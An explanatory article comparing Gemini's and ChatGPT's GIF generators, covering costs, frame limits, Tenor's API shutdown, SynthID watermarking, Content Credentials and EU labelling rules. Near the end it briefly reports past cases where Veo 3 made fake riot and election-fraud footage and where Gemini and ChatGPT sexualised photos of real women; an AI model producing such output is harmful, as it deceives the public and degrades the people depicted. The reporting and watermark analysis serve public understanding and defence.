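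17,376 × $12 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.2085

So a three-second clip from the current model costs a developer about 21 cents at 720p. The other resolutions follow from the prices per second that Atlas Cloud lists for 1.1 and TrustList for 1.2:

| Resolution | Three seconds with 1.1 | Three seconds with 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 360p | $0.09 | $0.07 |
| 720p | $0.30 | $0.21 |
| 1080p | $0.45 | $0.31 |
| 4K | $0.90 | $0.63 |

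Input costs $1.50 per million tokens, so even 10,000 tokens of instructions and reference pictures would add 1.5 cents to the cost of a GIF. Corrections add more, and a GIF that comes out right on the third attempt would cost about 63 cents at 720p.

TrustList also gives 1.2 a maximum output of 65,536 tokens, which at 5,792 tokens per second would be enough for only 11 seconds of video, not 15. Either the limit is wrong or Google counts long clips differently. A three-second clip is well within the limit.

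Google lists a standard still image from its Gemini 3.1 Flash Image model at 6.7 cents, so the 21-cent 720p clip costs about as much as three images. The same amount would buy about 28,000 tokens of text from Gemini 3.6 Flash, or roughly 20,000 English words. This helps explain why a few videos can use up a Gemini user's quota while ordinary questions barely affect it.

Google has not disclosed its own cost per GIF, which could differ from these figures because the developer price may include a profit or be set below cost to attract customers. If the app makes its GIFs at 360p, the equivalent developer price would be 7 cents.

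## Other ways to get a GIF, from ChatGPT to Giphy and Tenor

People can also get a GIF by asking ChatGPT for one or by searching a library such as Giphy or Tenor. ChatGPT's image model draws a few separate pictures, so its GIFs are probably choppier than Gemini's, though easier to correct. A library clip takes seconds to find and often comes from a film or TV show that the recipient knows. Google invited users to "say goodbye to searching" in its announcement. That makes sense when they want a GIF of their own cat, but searching still makes sense for most reaction GIFs.

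### ChatGPT's GIF feature

OpenAI added GIFs to ChatGPT on 4 November 2026 with Images 2.6, a new version of its image model. Users can describe an animation or upload a photo for ChatGPT to animate. The examples in OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), such as a moving brand mascot or a loop based on a product photo, would mostly suit businesses. *ChatGPT finally adds the image tool the internet has been waiting for* (Oberoi, 2026) suggests a more personal use, a set of GIFs of yourself looking happy, sad, angry or surprised.

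Access is simpler in ChatGPT than in Gemini, where free accounts can make GIFs only in certain countries. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Images 2.6 update can bring your photos to life* reported a day after the launch that Images 2.6 was available on every ChatGPT plan, including the free one. Someone in Istanbul or Rome without a paid plan for either service should be able to make a GIF in ChatGPT, but probably not in Gemini.

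ChatGPT also gives users more control over the finished animation. According to Oberoi, they can play it at half to double speed. This requires no new pictures, because the software only has to change the delay after each frame. Users can also edit individual frames. If the lasers come out of the cat's ears in one frame, the owner can correct only that frame, whereas Omni makes a complete new clip for every correction.

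Images 2.6 also lets users upload a reference picture once and reuse it across many edits. Graham Barlow, who tried the update for TechRadar, thought this could be more useful in the long run than GIFs.

According to OpenAI's *image generation* guide, developers can also make animated GIFs with both versions of the model, Flare for speed and Sunburst for detailed work. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* lists GIF as a format for new pictures but not for edits to existing ones, so developers may be unable to turn a photo directly into a GIF, even though ChatGPT users can. The compression setting the guide describes works only for JPEG and WebP, so developers have to shrink GIFs some other way.

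Artlist (2026), a company that sells access to several AI models, gives specific limits for GIFs made with the same OpenAI model. Each one has 2 to 12 frames and is at most 400 pixels across, and each frame stays on screen for between 0.02 and 2 seconds. These are Artlist's own settings, and ChatGPT may allow longer or larger GIFs. If it has similar limits, users have to choose between a smooth GIF and a long one:

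| Time per frame | Frames per second | Length with 12 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 s | 25 | 0.48 s |
| 0.1 s | 10 | 1.2 s |
| 0.25 s | 4 | 3 s |
| 2 s | 0.5 | 24 s |

Twelve frames last about half a second at the frame rate of ordinary video. For them to fill three seconds, the length of a Gemini GIF, each has to stay on screen for a quarter of a second. If a cat's tail swings through 90 degrees in one second, the motion looks smooth at 24 frames per second because the tail moves only 3.75 degrees between frames. At four frames per second, it moves 22.5 degrees at a time and looks like a series of poses.

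Having fewer frames does keep the file small. Before compression, a square GIF at Artlist's maximum size takes up 400 × 400 × 12 = 1,920,000 bytes, or about 1.9 MB, compared with 9.3 MB for the 72-frame widescreen clip worked out earlier. Smaller files suit stickers and reactions, which Artlist recommends the feature for.

### How an image model makes things move

According to gen-ai.news' *ChatGPT can now turn text prompts and photos into animated GIFs* (2026), OpenAI says that Images 2.6 keeps a subject consistent enough for flipbook-style animation, in which a series of slightly different pictures seems to move. OpenAI's example also looked to Oberoi like several frames playing in quick succession. Before Images 2.6, ChatGPT could only imitate a GIF by putting two slightly different pictures side by side.

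OpenAI has been secretive about how its image models work. When it released Images 2.0 earlier in 2026, it called the model "GPT for images" but would not say whether the model used diffusion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. The main alternative is an autoregressive model, which builds a picture piece by piece, each depending on the ones before it. OpenAI also declined to rule out a mixture of the two.

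There are at least two ways that an image model could make the frames of a GIF:

- **All on one sheet.** The model draws a single large picture with, say, twelve poses in a grid, and ordinary software cuts it up. The model can compare the poses as it draws them, which helps to keep the cat's markings the same. Twelve square frames of 400 pixels would fit on a sheet of 1,600 by 1,200 pixels, well within the model's maximum size.
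- **One at a time.** The model draws the first frame, then uses it as a reference for the second, and so on. Each frame can have more detail, but small errors may build up and then vanish abruptly when the GIF repeats.

Artlist's prices fit the second method better. It charges 50 credits per GIF frame at low quality, 90 at medium and 100 at high, the same as for a whole still image of ordinary size. A twelve-frame GIF at high quality therefore costs 1,200 credits. This is only weak evidence, because a reseller can set its prices however it likes.

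Drawing the frames one at a time could also be slow. OpenAI says Flare can make a low-quality image in as little as six seconds. At that speed, twelve frames in a row would take 72 seconds. The model could draw several at once, but then it couldn't use each finished frame as a guide for the next.

A video model such as Omni has an advantage with movement because it has learned from real footage. A ball knocked off a shelf speeds up as it falls, so if it drops one centimetre between the first two frames, it drops about three between the next two, then five, then seven. A video model can reproduce this pattern without calculating it because its training footage includes many falling objects. A model that has learned mainly from still pictures can draw a ball in mid-air, but still pictures contain little information about where the ball should be a moment later. If the model spaces the positions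 evenly, the ball falls at a constant speed and looks unnatural.

OpenAI may have trained Images 2.6 on video as well, or the model may plan the movement before it draws. Artlist's version has a setting for how much the model reasons first. Users who know how a movement should look can also supply some of the timing in the prompt. Artlist advises them to describe how the movement progresses across the frames, such as a cup that fills up and then starts to steam.

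The image model is probably better at text. Artlist calls legible writing its "standout strength", though the company earns money from the model. Google DeepMind listed inaccurate text as a weakness of the first Omni. A GIF caption also has to look the same in every frame, because even slight differences in the letters would make it wobble.

Looping may also be less of a problem for ChatGPT. The jump from the last frame back to the first stands out in a smooth video, where other frame changes are tiny, but it is easy to miss in a four-frame-per-second cartoon, where every frame change is a visible jump.

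Gemini is probably the better choice for a realistic cat knocking a glass off a table, and ChatGPT for a cartoon cat holding a sign that reads "NOT MY FAULT". These are predictions based on how the two kinds of model work, and anyone with access to both apps could test them in a few minutes by giving both the same two prompts.

| | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Video | Image |
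| Starting material | Text, photos or, in some places, video | Text or photos |
| Length | About 3 seconds | 2 to 12 frames in Artlist's version |
| Free accounts | Only in certain countries | Yes |
| Corrections | A new clip each time | Single frames and playback speed |
| Probable strength | Natural movement | Text and cartoons |

### Imagen 2's animated images

In 2024, Google gave Imagen 2, its image model at the time, a feature called text-to-live that turned a written description into a short moving picture. According to Android Authority's *Google's AI image generator can now make GIFs, but there's a catch*, each clip lasted four seconds at 24 frames per second and measured 360 by 640 pixels. Google said the clips could show a range of camera angles and movements and would stay consistent throughout.

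Only business customers could use it. The general public got Imagen's photo-editing tools instead and could make still images in Gemini.

The clips were closer to Gemini's current GIFs than to ChatGPT's. Each had 96 frames (four seconds at 24 frames per second), eight times the maximum in Artlist's version of Images 2.6. The frames were 360 by 640 pixels, which is Omni's lowest resolution turned upright to suit a phone. Stored as a GIF, a clip would take 360 × 640 × 96 bytes, or about 22 MB, before compression, which would be awkward to send in a group chat. Android Authority describes the clips as animated images "like GIFs", so it is unclear whether Google offered them as .gif files.

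Text-to-live doesn't seem to have become a consumer product. Google introduced Veo, a model built for video, in May 2024, a month after announcing text-to-live, and used it to bring video generation to the Gemini app in 2025. The 2026 GIF feature therefore continues Google's work on video models more than its work on Imagen.

### How Giphy and Tenor supply GIFs

Most people who send a GIF pick an existing one. They tap a GIF button in a messaging app, type a word such as "awkward" and choose from a grid of moving thumbnails. The clips usually come from an outside library such as Giphy or Tenor, the two best known.

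The app reaches the library through an API, a set of rules that lets one company's software request data from another's. A search for "awkward" works roughly like this:

1. The app sends the word to the library, often with the user's language and a content filter.
2. The library looks for clips with matching tags and ranks them, for example by how often people have chosen them after similar searches.
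3. It returns a list of web addresses, usually with several sizes and formats for each clip. The app loads small versions for the grid.
4. The user taps a clip, and the app sends it to the recipient, often as a video.

A GIF library can serve the same clip to millions of people, so each extra use costs it very little. Generating a new GIF takes computation that costs at least about 7 cents at Google's developer prices for Omni.

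Meta bought Giphy in 2020. The UK's competition regulator ordered Meta to sell Giphy, and Shutterstock, best known for stock photos, bought it in 2023.

Google has owned Tenor since 2018. People could already use Tenor inside Facebook Messenger at the time, and TechNews expected Google to combine it with Google's own services (*Google 收購 GIF 搜尋引擎 Tenor*, 2018). Google kept supplying clips to other companies' apps for another eight years.

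Google shut down Tenor's API on 30 June 2026. *Google Shuts Down Tenor API, Breaking GIF Pickers Across the Web* (Torres, 2026) lists Discord, X, Bluesky and WhatsApp among the affected apps. *Google закрыла Telegram, Discord и Х доступ к GIF-платформе Tenor* (Jin, 2026) adds Telegram and reports that Tenor will remain only in Google's own products. *Tus GIFs en WhatsApp van a cambiar desde hoy, gracias a Google* (Miranda, 2026) reports that WhatsApp users would notice a change in their GIFs from 30 June.

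The apps could build their own search, sign up with another library or remove the GIF button. Europa Press' *Google retira los GIFs de Tenor de 'apps' externas* (2026) says the closure forces X, WhatsApp and Discord to switch to other search services. People who used Tenor through these apps may therefore still have a GIF button, but the same search can bring up different clips.

Torres notes that Tenor's website and collection are still available. Someone who misses a particular clip can find it there, copy it and paste it into a chat. That takes about as many steps as pasting a GIF from Gemini, so the closure has removed some of Tenor's speed advantage over a generator. Gboard, Google's keyboard app, has long had a GIF search that uses Tenor, and as a Google product it should be able to keep it. If so, Android users can still send Tenor clips in WhatsApp by searching from the keyboard.

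The shutdown came less than five months before Google promoted Gemini as a replacement for searching, but the timing alone is poor evidence that Google planned the two together. Google kept Tenor for its own products, which it would have had little reason to do if it expected people to stop searching. OpenAI also released its GIF feature first, and competition with ChatGPT is enough to explain the launch of Gemini's.

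### Whether people can stop searching

Building on Google's promise, McNeal told readers they no longer needed Giphy or Tenor. Two requests show when that is true.

Giphy and Tenor have plenty of cat GIFs, probably including several with lasers coming out of the cat's eyes, but a cat owner won't find one of their own cat there. Before November, making one took video-editing skills or a friend who had them. With Gemini or ChatGPT, the owner needs only a photo and a one-sentence description. The same is true of a birthday GIF with the recipient's face, a joke about something that happened in the office that morning, or a loop of a small bakery's own bread.

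For the second, suppose a friend in a group chat asks who forgot to book the restaurant, and the person responsible wants to disappear. The obvious GIF is Homer Simpson backing into a hedge. A search for "Homer hedge" should find it in a few seconds, and anyone who recognises it will understand at once that the sender is embarrassed.

Gemini would do much worse here. Even if the GIF takes only a minute, the others may have moved on to choosing another restaurant. The user also has to describe the scene. Google's rules on copyrighted characters may block a request for Homer himself, and a request for "a man backing into a hedge" produces the same movement by a man the recipients have never seen, so they have to work out what he has to do with the restaurant.

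Research on GIFs supports the idea that a clip's source matters. For *The Perfect One*, a 2018 paper, Jialun Jiang, Casey Fiesler and Jed Brubaker interviewed 24 people about how they use GIFs in conversation. The interviewees relied on the source material and their relationship with the recipient to find a suitable clip, but these were also the main reason for misunderstandings. A film clip can bring a whole scene to mind for someone who has seen the film but mean very little to someone who hasn't. The study is too small to show how common either outcome is, but it explains why a well-chosen library clip can convey more than the picture alone.

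A generated GIF avoids some of those misunderstandings because the recipient doesn't need to recognize a film or show. It has to make sense by itself or through something the sender and recipient both know, such as the cat. This makes it a better choice for a family chat where the grandparents have never watched *The Simpsons*.

People can also tire of familiar clips. Carson (2026), in *You can now generate and edit GIFs with ChatGPT*, recommends the ChatGPT feature to readers who feel that the Homer clip "has been overdone". A new GIF is more surprising, though the novelty of AI-made GIFs may wear off too.

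Another advantage of searching is that people often don't know what they want until they see it. Someone who types "awkward" gets a page of candidates, perhaps a grimace, a slow blink and a penguin walking away, and can pick one. A generator makes one GIF from one description, so the user has to come up with the idea first. Gemini's templates for reaction memes help with this, but they offer far less choice than a library.

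There is little usage data on which kind of request is more common. OpenAI says people make 4 billion images a week with its tools, and Oberoi reports this is about a billion more than in September. These totals cover every kind of image, and OpenAI published them on the day GIFs arrived, so they show that people are generating more images but don't measure GIF use. The GIF button was built for quick replies, though, and a search is still faster and usually clearer for those.

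The two methods also work well together. The person who forgot the restaurant could upload a selfie and ask Gemini to show them backing slowly into a hedge. The GIF would be new and personal, but friends would get the reference only because they had seen the original clip so many times.

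## How a Gemini GIF can be recognised as AI-made, and what Google forbids

Videos that Gemini Omni makes in the Gemini app carry an invisible watermark called SynthID. They also carry Content Credentials, which are signed data recording how the file was made. Google's wording implies that GIFs get both, but doesn't mention them specifically. The watermark will probably survive the reduction to a GIF's 256 colours. Content Credentials are easily lost when people share a file. Google bans sexually explicit and deceptive clips, and EU law now requires AI companies to mark what their systems generate.

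### How SynthID works

SynthID changes a picture's pixels too slightly for people to see, but software can detect the changes. A much simpler watermark, applied to a greyscale frame of 480 by 270 pixels (129,600 in all), shows how this is possible. A secret pattern randomly labels each pixel plus or minus. The software makes every plus pixel one brightness level lighter, out of 256, and every minus pixel one level darker.

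A detector that knows the pattern compares the two groups. In a marked frame, the plus pixels are on average two levels brighter than the minus pixels. In an unmarked frame, the averages should be almost equal. If brightness typically varies by 20 levels across the picture, the difference due to chance is about:

2 × 20 ÷ √129,600 = 0.11 levels

The watermark's difference of two levels is 18 times as large as the chance difference, so the detector finds it easily. If dithering adds random errors of about 15 levels per pixel, the total variation rises to √(20² + 15²) = 25 levels and the chance difference to 0.14, but the watermark's difference is still 14 times as large.

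Resizing the frame would put a fixed pattern out of step with the pixels, so SynthID uses two neural networks instead. An encoder adds the watermark and a decoder looks for it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how Google trains such a pair:

1. The encoder makes a slightly changed copy of a picture.
2. The training software alters both marked and unmarked pictures in everyday ways, such as resizing, cropping or compressing them.
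3. The decoder estimates whether each picture contains the watermark.
4. The software adjusts the networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes, while keeping the watermark invisible.

If x is the original picture and f(x) is the marked copy, the last condition is:

d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here d measures how different the two pictures look and ε is the largest difference allowed. A larger ε would make the watermark easier to detect but also easier to see.

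The decoder produces a score, and Google sets the minimum that counts as a detection. The system can also return no verdict when a score is unclear. The watermark can carry a hidden message, for example to distinguish pictures made by different models.

Google applies SynthID after a model has generated the picture, so the same system works with all its models. By October 2025 it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. Google hasn't explained when the app marks a GIF, but the sensible time is before conversion to GIF, because once a frame has only 256 colours, software can't make a pixel one level brighter unless the palette includes that colour.

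### How well the watermark survives

Snyder reports in *Gemini can now tell you whether a video was generated with Google* that Google says SynthID can withstand cropping, filters, changes of frame rate and lossy compression. If so, it may also survive converting a video to a GIF, which loses detail by cutting the colours to 256 and often changes the frame rate.

The best published figures come from Gowal and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They tested SynthID-O, a version for outside partners, on 10,000 photographs at 512 by 512 pixels. They altered the photos in 30 ways, first at random strengths and then at the strongest setting for each. They set the detector to wrongly flag an average of one in 1,000 unmarked pictures, even under the strongest alterations. The table compares SynthID-O with WAM, a watermark from Meta that came second overall.

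| Alteration | SynthID-O detected | WAM detected | SynthID-O misses per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0 |
| All types, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% | 2 |
| All types, strongest setting | 99.72% | 83.37% | 28 |
| Combinations, strongest setting | 98.06% | 55.96% | 194 |

The main results don't include a separate figure for GIF conversion, but Gowal and colleagues list compression and quantization among the everyday changes a watermark should survive. Reducing a picture to a palette is a form of quantization, so the results suggest that SynthID would usually survive in a GIF of a realistic scene. But the test pictures had about twice as many pixels as a 480 by 270 frame, and the version in the Gemini app may perform differently.

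Cartoons are harder to watermark. Gowal and colleagues found that logos, pixel art and other pictures with few colours were difficult to watermark invisibly or robustly, and they say a system can leave nearly uniform images unmarked. A GIF of a flat orange cartoon cat on a white background might therefore have no watermark, or a weaker one than a GIF of a real cat on a patterned sofa.

Having many frames may make the watermark easier to detect, because a detector that checks all 72 has more evidence than one that checks a single picture. But 72 frames provide less evidence than 72 unrelated pictures would, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and may lose the watermark in the same places.

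Even with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, a sizeable share of alarms can be false when most of the files people check are unmarked. Suppose people check 100,000 pictures and 1,000 of them carry the watermark. The detector finds almost all of those, but it also flags about 99 of the 99,000 unmarked pictures, so about one alarm in eleven is false. Google may use a stricter setting for the public, but it gave no error rates when it launched video checking in the Gemini app, as PPC Land pointed out.

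### Content Credentials

Content Credentials, by contrast, leave the picture itself unchanged. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The software that makes a file attaches a record of how it did so, including whether it used AI. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file's contents, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can then check that the signature is genuine and that the contents still match the hash.

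A successful credentials check gives more detail than a watermark. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page from August 2026, says Gemini can show who signed the data, what the file consists of and how people edited it. A photographer can also attach credentials to an ordinary photo, so their presence alone doesn't mean a picture is AI-made.

The C2PA standard supports GIF. The signed data goes into an application block, the kind Netscape used for looping. But converting a video to GIF creates a new file that doesn't match the video's signature, so Google's converter would have to write and sign new credentials for the GIF. FFmpeg and other ordinary converters don't do this.

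Even if the downloaded GIF has credentials, the recipient may not get them. Many websites and messaging apps discard attached data when they process an upload, and an app that delivers the GIF as an MP4 creates another file, which may not include the credentials. Gowal and colleagues note that such data "is often stripped accidentally". A GIF without credentials could still be a Gemini GIF that lost them when it was shared.

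### What Google promises for GIFs

Google DeepMind's *Creating your prompts*, a page about Omni, says that content made or edited with the model in the Gemini app includes SynthID and Content Credentials. A Gemini GIF fits that description, but the page doesn't mention GIFs. The announcement that McNeal quotes doesn't mention watermarks. The app probably watermarks the GIF's frames, because it watermarks all its videos, but it is less certain that the .gif file contains signed Content Credentials.

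Google's tools can also add a visible mark, which viewers can spot without software. In November 2025, Google kept this mark on images from free and AI Pro accounts, according to TechRadar's *You can now ask the Gemini app if an image was made*. Google made the mark optional in August 2026, according to Bonk's *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (2026). Miranda's *Gemini ya te deja borrar la marca de agua de tus fotos* (2026) lists Omni among the models with this option. Turning off the mark leaves SynthID and the C2PA data in place, according to Gizchina's *Google Finally Lets You Remove Gemini's Visible AI Watermark* (2026).

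| | SynthID | Content Credentials | Visible mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni videos from the Gemini app | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Gemini GIFs | Very likely | Implied, but less certain | Unclear |
| After conversion to 256 colours | Probably still detectable | Lost unless the converter adds new data | Still visible |
| After sharing in an app | Probably still detectable | Often lost | Still visible |

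Someone with access to the feature could check much of this in a few minutes by downloading several GIFs and running them through Google's detection tools.

### Checking a suspicious GIF

Someone who receives a GIF of a politician falling off a stage can sign in to Gemini, upload the file and ask whether Google AI made it. According to Google's help page, Gemini accepts one image, video or audio file at a time, up to 100 MB, and videos must be shorter than 90 seconds. Users get about ten checks for each file type in 24 hours. A three-second GIF is well within the length and size limits.

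The page doesn't list file formats, so it isn't clear whether Gemini accepts a .gif file, or whether it would treat one as an image or a video. A check designed for still images might look only at the first frame, which could affect the result. If Gemini rejects the file, the recipient can take a screenshot of one frame, which the page advises cropping tightly around the picture. A screenshot can preserve the watermark but not the Content Credentials.

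For a video, Gemini reports which parts contain the SynthID watermark. Google says Gemini's answer combines the SynthID scan with the model's own reasoning. If Gemini finds SynthID, Google's AI made or edited at least part of the picture. A politician shown falling on a stage, for example, might really have been there, with only the fall added.

Google's AI may have made a picture even if Gemini finds no watermark in it, because the watermark may be undetectable after many alterations. The help page says this, but it also says that if Gemini finds no watermark, Google's AI did not make the picture. Gemini can also give an unclear result, for example if a picture has too little detail or the edit was very small.

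The GIF might also come from ChatGPT. OpenAI uses SynthID too, but Gemini recognises only Google's watermarks. A separate website, SynthID Detector, covers both companies. Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that the site was open to everyone from 7 October. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that it also finds watermarks from NVIDIA and Kakao, that Apple's will follow, and that users must log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. The site is probably the better choice for a GIF of unknown origin, but it can't identify AI-made pictures that never had a SynthID watermark.

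### What Google forbids

Google doesn't appear to have published separate rules for GIFs, so its general rules for AI-generated media apply. The rules most likely to affect ordinary users concern uploads. On its video help page, Google tells people to upload only photos they have the right to use and not to violate anyone's copyright or privacy. People who break the rules can lose their accounts, and Gemini may refuse to make a video or may remove one it has already made.

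Users can make GIFs of real people, but not to deceive, harass or harm anyone. A birthday GIF of a friend wearing a crown is fine if the friend agrees. A realistic GIF that shows a colleague drunk at work could break the rules even if the user took the original photo.

The rules for developers are more specific. In October, Google's guide to Omni 1.1 listed uploads of images showing "certain recognizable people" as unsupported, without specifying which people. Developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK also couldn't upload and edit images containing minors. If the Gemini app has the same restriction, a parent in Berlin can't turn a photo of their child into a GIF.

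Google has stricter controls on avatars, digital versions of users that can appear in Omni videos. Users must first record themselves speaking a series of numbers, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*, and Google says only the owner can use the avatar. Uploading a photo of someone else doesn't involve this identity check, so Google has to rely more on its filters and on users following the rules.

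The Omni model card prohibits sexually explicit, violent and hateful uses, as well as misinformation. Omni's filters check both the prompt and the finished video, so they can catch a harmful result from an innocent-looking request. The filters vary by region, so Gemini might accept a prompt in one country and block it in another.

Copyright is harder to enforce automatically because a film still doesn't show whether the person uploading it has permission to use it. Google therefore makes users responsible for having the necessary rights. Even if Gemini generates a GIF of a famous cartoon character, a bakery may not have the legal right to use it in an advertisement.

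### Safety tests and past failures

The model card for the first Omni lists four types of safety work. Google ran automated and human evaluations throughout and after training. Specialists from outside the development team tried to make the model break its rules, a practice called red teaming, and automated systems did the same on a larger scale. Google also carried out ethics and safety reviews before release.

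The tests covered deliberate misuse and harmful results from innocent requests. For example, an innocent request for a playful GIF of a friend could produce something sexual or demeaning. The card omits how many attacks the testers tried and how many succeeded, so outsiders can't judge how well the safeguards work. It also dates from May, before the two later versions and the GIF feature.

Google held back the ability to change what people say in existing videos while it studied the risks. This doesn't affect GIFs, which are silent, but a GIF can still show someone doing something they never did.

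Safeguards on earlier Google models have sometimes failed. In June 2025, *Time* reported that Veo 3, then Google's video model, could make convincing footage of invented riots and election fraud. Google replied that it had clear policies to protect users and that the videos contained SynthID. After *Time* contacted it, Google also said it would add a visible watermark. That December, *Wired* reported that Gemini and ChatGPT could turn photos of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis. Google said its policies prohibited sexually explicit content and that its tools were getting better at following them.

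Both reports predate Omni, and Google may have fixed the specific problems. They are still relevant to GIFs, because a fake riot or a sexualised picture of a real person can do harm even in a silent three-second clip.

### The EU's labelling rule

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires generative AI providers to mark their output in a form that software can read. The marks must be as effective and reliable as is technically feasible, given the type of content and the cost. The law applies to Gemini's GIFs in Germany, where even free accounts can make them, and reportedly the same is true in France. Article 50 doesn't cover GIFs offered only to users in the UK, which is outside the EU.

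The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. The European Commission had proposed February 2027, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states settled on the earlier date in May 2026. It is arguable whether the GIF feature qualified for the delay, because Omni 1.2 came out in November but the Gemini app is much older. Both dates had passed by 5 December, so Google has to comply either way.

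SynthID and Content Credentials both suit this rule because software can read them. In a draft code of practice from December 2025, the Commission favoured combining several kinds of mark, including signed data and an invisible watermark. This helps with GIFs because the watermark can remain after an app discards the signed data. However, if the watermark often failed to survive Google's own conversion, the company would struggle to argue that its marking was effective. Companies that break Article 50 face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

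Article 50 also covers people who use AI professionally to make deepfakes, which are realistic but false pictures of existing people, objects, places or events. They must disclose that the pictures are artificial, and the delay for older systems doesn't affect this duty. If a Munich bakery posts a realistic GIF of the mayor eating its pretzels, it has to tell viewers that AI made it. An invisible watermark isn't enough, so the bakery must add its own label if it turns off Gemini's visible mark.

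For obvious satire or fiction, the disclosure can be less prominent so that it doesn't spoil the work. Private use is exempt, so the owner of the laser-eyed cat can send the GIF to friends in Munich without a label. Few people would mistake it for real footage.
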